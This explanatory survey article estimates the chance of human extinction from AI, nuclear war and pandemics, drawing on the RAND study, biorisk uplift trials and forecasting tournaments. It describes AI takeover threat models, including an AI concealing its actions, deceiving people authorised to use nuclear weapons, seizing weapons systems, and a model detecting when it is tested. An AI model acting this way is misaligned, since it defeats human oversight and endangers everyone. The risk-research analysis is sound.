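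Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't much change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived it. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers, but the death toll matters more for comparing AI with nuclear war or disease as a cause of extinction, and for honesty with the public. One commenter on Soares's essay said anyone who doubts that a takeover would kill everyone shouldn't say it would, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, saying he expects every likely outcome to involve something he would call death.

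## Could AI cause extinction through war, disease or the climate?

Resource conversion would need an industry far larger than any that exists, but nuclear weapons, dangerous microbes and a warming climate already exist. An AI, or a person with an AI's help, might use them against everyone. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon published a study of whether an AI could cause extinction by these means.

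### The RAND study

Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count a collapse of society that left survivors as extinction.

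| Threat | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most likely not | People are too numerous and dispersed, even if all 12,000 or so warheads go off |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move to cooler places, even the poles |
| Much more potent greenhouse gases | Possibly, in principle | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

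The nuclear finding fits the simulations of nuclear winter, in which about a billion people are still alive two years after the worst war. The team thought a pathogen could probably be designed to kill almost everyone it infected, but it would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves. The potent greenhouse gases are in one way the most worrying case, because they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and survivors couldn't wait for the danger to pass. According to the team, enough of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but it is unclear whether an AI could release enough before people stopped it.

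The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to support it.

The last of these matters because an AI that stopped running when the power stations failed could not kill the scattered survivors of a collapse.

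Vermeer finds it plausible that developers could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because that would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and fund AI safety research. The first three measures would help whether the danger came from an AI or from people, but they would do little against an AI that used some other method.

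### What an AI in control could do

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of these dangers, objected that the study gives no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to three known threats. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, about one in 8,000, and led the country to surrender. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

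This is a serious gap in the study. The obstacles in the table depend on people being free to flee, isolate themselves or resist, and people under an AI's control might not be. But the Rotterdam example is about gaining control, and what happens afterwards depends on what the winner wants. The occupiers murdered most of the country's Jews, while most other Dutch people survived. The Observatory's reply leaves open whether extinction would follow an AI takeover, and Greenblatt guesses that the chance is 25%.

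The reply is also hard to test, since no study could rule out an unspecified method used over unlimited time. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

The RAND study can't settle the argument about resource conversion either. Its scenarios require an AI that aims to cause extinction, and Vermeer writes that none of them could happen by accident, whereas resource conversion would kill people only as a side effect. The study's other requirements would mostly still apply, because the AI would have to control land and factories and run them without human workers. The study therefore gives some reason to think that a takeover would be difficult, but little reason to think that people would be safe after one. Its finding about greenhouse gases supports one step of the argument, since it implies that industry could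 make the whole planet uninhabitable without anyone hunting for survivors.

Moon has since worked on a different approach. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists use such models to study, among other things, how species compete for food and space. This competition is closer to resource conversion than a list of weapons is.

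### AI as a multiplier

An AI with no aim of its own could still make a catastrophe that people start more likely or more severe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) analyses this with a formula much like the one Liu and colleagues use:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

A threat is someone or something with the intent and ability to do harm. The Federation thinks AI may raise all three factors by giving attackers new abilities, adding complexity that hides faults, and leaving people less time to respond. As a hypothetical example, if AI raised each factor by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large, because the factors are multiplied together.

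How much this matters for extinction depends on which step AI changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a global nuclear war and a 0.1% chance that such a war leaves no human survivors. The chance of extinction is then 0.01%. If AI doubles the chance of war, the expected number of deaths doubles, but the chance of extinction is still only 0.02%. If a hostile AI survives the war and raises the chance that there are no human survivors to 10%, the chance of extinction is 1%, even if war is no more likely.

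In an analysis of how people might misuse advanced AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks war as the biggest threat. It expects AI-enhanced cyberattacks and biological weapons to become dangerous first, followed by autonomous drones, automated strategic command and faster weapons research. Automated command could be especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because officials who have to act at machine speed have less time to recognise a false alarm.

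According to the Observatory, RAND's full report treats two ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons as serious risks. An AI could deceive the people authorised to use the weapons, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons systems. RAND's researchers don't class these as extinction risks because they doubt that one nuclear winter would kill everyone. The two judgements are consistent, since AI could make a nuclear war much more likely without making the winter after it any longer.

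The new abilities are easiest to see in attacks on infrastructure. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped them write working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the core of Linux, an operating system that many of the world's servers use.

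Defenders benefit too, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. But restricting the model gave them little extra time. About two weeks later, OpenAI put models with comparable abilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*.

An attacker who shut down power and water across several continents could kill a great many people, much as in the Wildfire scenario. Subsistence farmers who never relied on these networks would be the least affected, so cyberattacks mainly risk causing extinction in combination with something else.

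### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to carry them out seldom have the necessary expertise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that AI could supply some of that expertise, but experts disagree about how worried to be because no AI-enabled attack has happened. Researchers therefore measure "uplift", or how much better people do at related but safe tasks with AI than without it.

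Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no training except in safety and a short course on using AI. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. The rest had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

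Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

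That range includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore better evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models than against a moderate one. It also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

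One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that bad advice also contributed to the result (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

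For one task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and that 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had been on the right track and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

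AI makes a much larger difference to biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. With AI, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often scored even higher on their own. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently didn't get the best out of the models, perhaps because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

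One of the researchers on the laboratory trial wrote in a METR post (2026) that scores like these were the reason for running it. An AI had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether that would help a novice do laboratory work. The models of mid-2025 seem to have helped a little.

### More attackers or deadlier weapons

The studies of novices are about how many people could make a virus, but the risk of extinction also depends on how deadly the worst virus would be. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of terrorism, which assumes one attack a year, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 7,000 per century. If AI made attacks ten times as frequent, the chance would rise to about 1 in 700. If AI also made the deadliest attacks more common relative to small ones, so that the model's exponent *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.4, it would be about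 1 in 76. The model is too crude for these totals to be reliable, but in it the second change multiplies the risk by almost as much as the first.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks that chatbots have had a "relatively limited" net effect on biological risk so far, according to a *New York Times* analysis reported by the Greek site enikos.gr in September 2026. The analysis described a greater concern about AI trained directly on genetic data, which can already design viable viruses that have never existed in nature. It also reported that Anthropic had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons. Some suspicious requests seem to have come from state laboratories. These laboratories already employ skilled biologists, so a trial with undergraduates is a poor guide to how AI could help them.

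### What the developers have decided

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, meet its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry and its more serious "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the decision and doubts, without much confidence, that the models should also be rated Critical in biology.

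These ratings do not prove that a model is dangerous, because a company can act before anyone has shown that it is. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. A High or Critical rating is also not an estimate of extinction risk, since a model could help someone kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival.

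SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of OpenAI's model, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. More worryingly, an early version tested without its external filters rarely refused requests for help in evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. However, OpenAI found that the model shows more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it is being tested, so its behaviour in tests is less reliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

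These safeguards mainly target people who misuse AI. An AI that set out to make a weapon for its own purposes would be a different problem, and so far a hypothetical one. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security Newswire, October 2026) says there is no public evidence that any AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project.

### How to count a disaster with two causes

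The same pandemic or war can belong to either kind of pathway, depending on what the AI does in it:

| Scenario | Whose aim is it? | What do the last survivors face? |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to design a virus | The person's | A pandemic, which isolation may stop |
| Automated systems turn a crisis into a nuclear war | Nobody's | A nuclear winter, which fades |
| A misaligned AI releases a virus to remove opposition | The AI's | A pandemic, then an AI that may still want their land |

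The third scenario could look exactly like the first in its early stages. Doctors would see the same illness, and investigators might not know for months whether a person or an AI was behind it. A scenario can also change category partway through. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if highly autonomous AI arrives, a vulnerability such as poor oversight could let the AI itself become a threat.

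Differing definitions of AI risk make it easy to count the same catastrophe twice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, includes misaligned AI, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious people among the dangers of superintelligence. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics as separate hazards. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who estimated the risk from AI using the broader definition and then added RAND's other hazards would count a pandemic that began with AI misuse twice.

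Suppose a table gives a 3% chance of extinction from AI and 2% from pandemics, and both figures include the same 0.5% for pandemics that people create with AI. The rows add up to 5%, but the real total is 4.5%. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the rows will add up correctly if each scenario appears in only one row. The simplest solution is to give AI-assisted pandemics their own row, which leaves 2.5% for other AI risks and 1.5% for other pandemics.

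Even then, the new row doesn't show how much of the risk AI causes, because some of the attackers might have succeeded without it. If those attackers account for 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points, removing AI's help would lower the risk by only 0.3 points.

The benefits of prevention can overlap in the same way. If safeguards on AI halved the risk in this row, it would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. Better protective equipment for essential workers might then halve the remaining risk, reducing it by another 0.125 percentage points. A government that evaluated the policies separately would credit each with a reduction of 0.25 points and expect the two together to remove the whole risk.

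## How likely do experts and forecasters think each pathway is?

Nearly every published probability of human extinction is somebody's judgement, because there are no past cases to count. These estimates differ by factors of ten or more, partly because people have estimated different outcomes. But in each of the main sources that compare several causes, AI has the highest estimated probability of causing the worst outcome by about 2100.

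### The main estimates

In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Oxford poll, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. In 2020, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and about 1 in 6 from all causes together.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed and ran the XPT, a tournament that brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median expert gave 6%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

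Surveys of AI researchers cover only the AI pathway. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. The research group AI Impacts ran a newer survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from Smartmania. That same month, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

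| Source and year | Method | Endpoint | Horizon | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference poll, median | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | One author's judgement | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 17% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament, median | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
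| XPT experts, 2022 | Tournament, median | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.01% | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey, median | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Survey, median | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None reported | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| Hubinger, 2026 | One person's judgement | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | – | – | – | – |

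The rows are not directly comparable. Ord's figures include permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, and the AI researchers' figures include a future in which people survive but are disempowered. In the XPT, specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics each estimated the risk from their own subject, while the 6% for all causes comes from the experts as a whole.

Estimates from outside the table vary even more. In a post about the XPT's AI forecasts, Rose Hadshar lists earlier estimates of existential or extinction risk from AI that range from 0.0005% by 2120 to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. For nuclear war, the Forecasting Research Institute lists a range of 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. The estimates again use different endpoints, but this doesn't come close to explaining such large gaps.

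According to Hadshar's list, the median participant in the 2008 poll gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a billion people and the same chance that it would kill everyone. Participants seem to have assumed that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest.

### A limit on natural extinction

For natural causes there is at least a record of survival. The limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that *Extinction of the human species* reports comes from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and works out at about 0.01% a century. If the chance of extinction is *p* each year, then:

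P(surviving *T* years) = (1 − *p*)^*T*

The genus *Homo*, modern humans and their extinct relatives, is about two million years old. If its yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 870,000, it would have had about a 10% chance of surviving that long. At ten times that risk, the chance would have been about one in ten billion. A natural risk much above the limit is therefore hard to believe.

Seth Baum, who also studies global catastrophic risk, objects that humanity's distant past is weak evidence of how modern civilisation would withstand a natural hazard. Stone Age hunters had no electricity grid for a solar storm to damage and no worldwide grain trade for a volcanic eruption to disrupt. This is a strong objection to using the past to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, but a weaker one for extinction, because people who live by hunting or subsistence farming should be about as hard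 to kill as their ancestors were.

In the table, the 2008 poll's median figure for natural pandemics alone is 0.05% by 2100, about five times the limit for all natural causes combined over the same period. That could be right only if something about modern life, such as air travel, had made natural disease much more dangerous to the species, despite modern medicine. The superforecasters' figures for natural pandemics and other natural hazards add up to about 0.006% by 2100, which is within the limit.

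### How the tournament worked

XPT participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they argued, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy.

Accurate forecasts of extinction are hard to reward because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. The idea is that people who have thought hard about a question should be good at predicting the conclusions of others who have done the same.

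Forecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among all superforecasters but 0.088% in their top-scoring fifth, and 3% among all AI experts but 0.24% in their top fifth, which was only five people. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a small group who had often discussed forecasts together, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

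The choice of experts also raises doubts. The organisers recruited them through advertisements, academic departments and organisations that work on existential risk, which probably attracted people who were already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought he knew as much about the risk as any expert he met. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small part of the field.

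The organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments might give somebody dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered these questions privately in surveys before and after the tournament. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biology experts completed the later survey. The 1% figure for engineered pandemics in the table comes from their answers.

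### From catastrophe to extinction

XPT forecasters separately estimated the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The last column below shows the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure, which is roughly how often forecasters expect a catastrophe to leave almost nobody alive. This is close to the final factor in the layered model.

| Group and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
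|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters: nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters: engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Superforecasters: natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Experts: AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Experts: nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Experts: engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Experts: natural pathogens | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

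These shares are approximate, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median forecaster's own estimate. Still, superforecasters clearly thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (almost twice as likely), but AI more likely to cause extinction (about five times as likely). AI ranks first as a cause of extinction in their forecasts because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to leave almost no survivors.

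The reversal depends on the date. For 2050, superforecasters again put nuclear war ahead for catastrophe (1.83% against 0.73%) and AI ahead for extinction (0.03% against 0.01%). For 2030, they put nuclear war ahead for both, giving it a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, ten times their figure for AI. This makes sense if they thought that nuclear weapons were already dangerous in 2022 and that AI would take decades to become so.

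For both outcomes by 2100, AI experts gave higher probabilities for AI than nuclear experts gave for nuclear war. Each group was assessing the danger it had chosen to study, so this doesn't show that experts as a whole rank AI first. The superforecasters' ranking is a better comparison because the same people answered both questions.

Experts put the probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens about four times as high as superforecasters did, and the probability of extinction a hundred times as high. The experts may have had in mind something like the Stealth scenario, in which people don't learn of the infection in time to isolate themselves, but nobody can check because the organisers asked participants not to write down their reasons. There were only seven experts, so one or two different opinions could also have changed the median a great deal.

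For nuclear war, the two groups' figures differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war, and its summary of the teams' notes supports this. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Several also suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control produce more alarming models, though one team admitted that alarming models might lead people to campaign.

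The teams had trouble even deciding how often nuclear catastrophes had happened. Most said never, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which made one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change an estimate tenfold or more. Some forecasters used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened:

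highest plausible yearly chance ≈ 3 / number of years without the event

After 77 years, the rule gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which would make a catastrophe by 2100 more than 95% likely. This limit is not a best guess, and it is too high to be much help. Forecasters therefore had to rely on near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and on their own judgment of how close each one came to war.

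A later study surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear war alone, according to *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that the experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the superforecasters gave a significantly lower figure. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters in the XPT. The 5% figure is for catastrophe, so it can't be compared with the extinction figures in the first table.

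### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument in the XPT didn't bring the two groups together, although its organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. In the private surveys on pathogens, the groups moved further apart on the likelihood of extinction from engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Half of the 14 biology experts who answered the first survey didn't answer the second, so some of the change may reflect who stayed.

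Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this lack of movement puzzling if people weigh new evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

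People who gave a high risk estimate for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This suggests that each estimate partly reflects a general outlook, perhaps about how fragile humanity is, as well as the arguments about that particular threat.

In a follow-up question after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. This helps separate two sources of disagreement about AI.

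| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the XPT's main figures because only some participants answered the follow-up. Without the assumption, the experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters'. With it, the ratio is still six, so most of the disagreement is not about whether AGI will arrive in time. If the deadline is 2200, the ratio falls to just over two. Superforecasters seem to have thought that AGI might well be dangerous but would take longer to cause the worst harm. They may also have been less sure than the experts how powerful AGI would be. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about its power.

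Medians also don't show how far individuals disagreed. In the figures from *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which exclude everyone who answered zero, one participant in twenty still put the yearly chance of extinction from AI at about 1 in 80 million or less. That is about one in a million over 78 years, or 1/30,000 of the AI experts' median.

### What the accuracy check can show

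By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue.

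Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so soon, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

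Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress may have had only a limited effect on their estimates of extinction risk. When a follow-up question asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still well below the experts' figure without that assumption. Someone who thinks AI will become powerful but remain under control can be quite wrong about its speed and still have a low estimate of extinction.

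The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of risk by 2100 were also all close to zero. The check therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one group's extinction figures to the other's. It does give some reason to use a group's median rather than any one person's forecast, since the median was considerably more accurate than the typical participant.

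Surviving until 2100 would be little evidence for either the superforecasters' or the experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and the experts at 3%, which leaves a 99.62% or 97% chance of avoiding it. Survival is therefore only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure as on the experts'. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* makes the same point.

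Forecasts with nearer dates will be more useful. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The result will help show which group judged AI progress better, but not whether AGI tends to kill people.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had expected these problems before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and there are few good short-term indicators of long-run outcomes. Tetlock shared this view even though he favours tournaments and helped to run the XPT.

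### What AI researchers say

The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways. One version asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who responded. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

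In the December 2024 survey, 1,489 people estimated the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median was 10% and the mean was 18%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything and that the survey gives non-experts little to go on.

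The median doubled between the surveys, but this may overstate how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in the middle of the group could move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by less than two percentage points. The newer answers were also almost two years old by the time AI Impacts published them.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey took part. If people who worry about AI were more willing to answer, the median is too high for the field as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear doom from AI. For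 some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at every task.

The extinction question quoted above doesn't include that assumption, so this part of his complaint applies to other questions. But his refusal shows how a sceptic can drop out of the results. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Better methods can reduce bias, but nine in ten people didn't answer, and nobody can be sure how their answers would have changed the median.

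Self-selection can strongly affect these estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The organisers changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, which may explain part of the difference from the survey's result. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also unlikely to resemble AI researchers in general.

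The same applies to statements by individual employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Both gave their estimates in interviews published in 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI. Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. These estimates show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is among their colleagues.

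### Turning takeover into extinction

Several of the AI figures include futures in which people survive. If all of Ord's 10% came from AI takeover, and a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt first guessed, then:

P(extinction from AI) = 10% × 25% = 2.5%

This figure for AI would still be far above Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, even if every existential catastrophe from nuclear war killed everyone. The comparison with engineered pandemics is closer. Ord's 3.3% estimate for pandemics also includes outcomes with survivors. If extinction made up more than three-quarters of that 3.3%, pandemics would be a likelier cause of extinction than AI. If it made up a third, the figure for pandemics would be 1.1%, less than half the figure for AI.

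The same conversion would reduce the AI researchers' latest median from 10% to 2.5% if they were all thinking of takeover. Some were probably thinking mainly of extinction, which would make the reduction smaller. Hubinger's figure needs no conversion because he explicitly meant all humans dying. If 95% of takeovers killed everyone, rather than 25%, Ord's figure would fall only to 9.5%.

### Are the numbers inflated?

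The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of blog posts that well-known risk estimates, including Ord's, are exaggerated. He examines the arguments behind them and finds too little to support such high figures. The XPT forecasts give his view some support. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics is about three times the figure from the tournament's biology experts and more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure.

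Ord wrote that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts the risk from AI between about 3% and 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%, so even by his own account it isn't certain which is greater. A second reply to Thorstad is that low figures need support as much as high ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI did not come from a model, and within three years AI's progress had badly surprised them.

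In 2020, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox made a broader criticism after reviewing methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards. They found no single best method, but concluded that researchers often repeat figures that came from poor use of a method when better ones were available. For instance, an informal conference poll from 2008 still appears beside much more careful work, including in the table above. Baum replied that better methods generally take more effort, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. A government can see that better masks for essential workers would be worth buying without knowing the exact chance of a pandemic.

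Even careful methods may not make forecasts of existential risk reliable. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, written by someone who usually trusts the combined predictions on forecasting websites, finds none of the combined forecasts of existential risk reliable. One reason it gives is a review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

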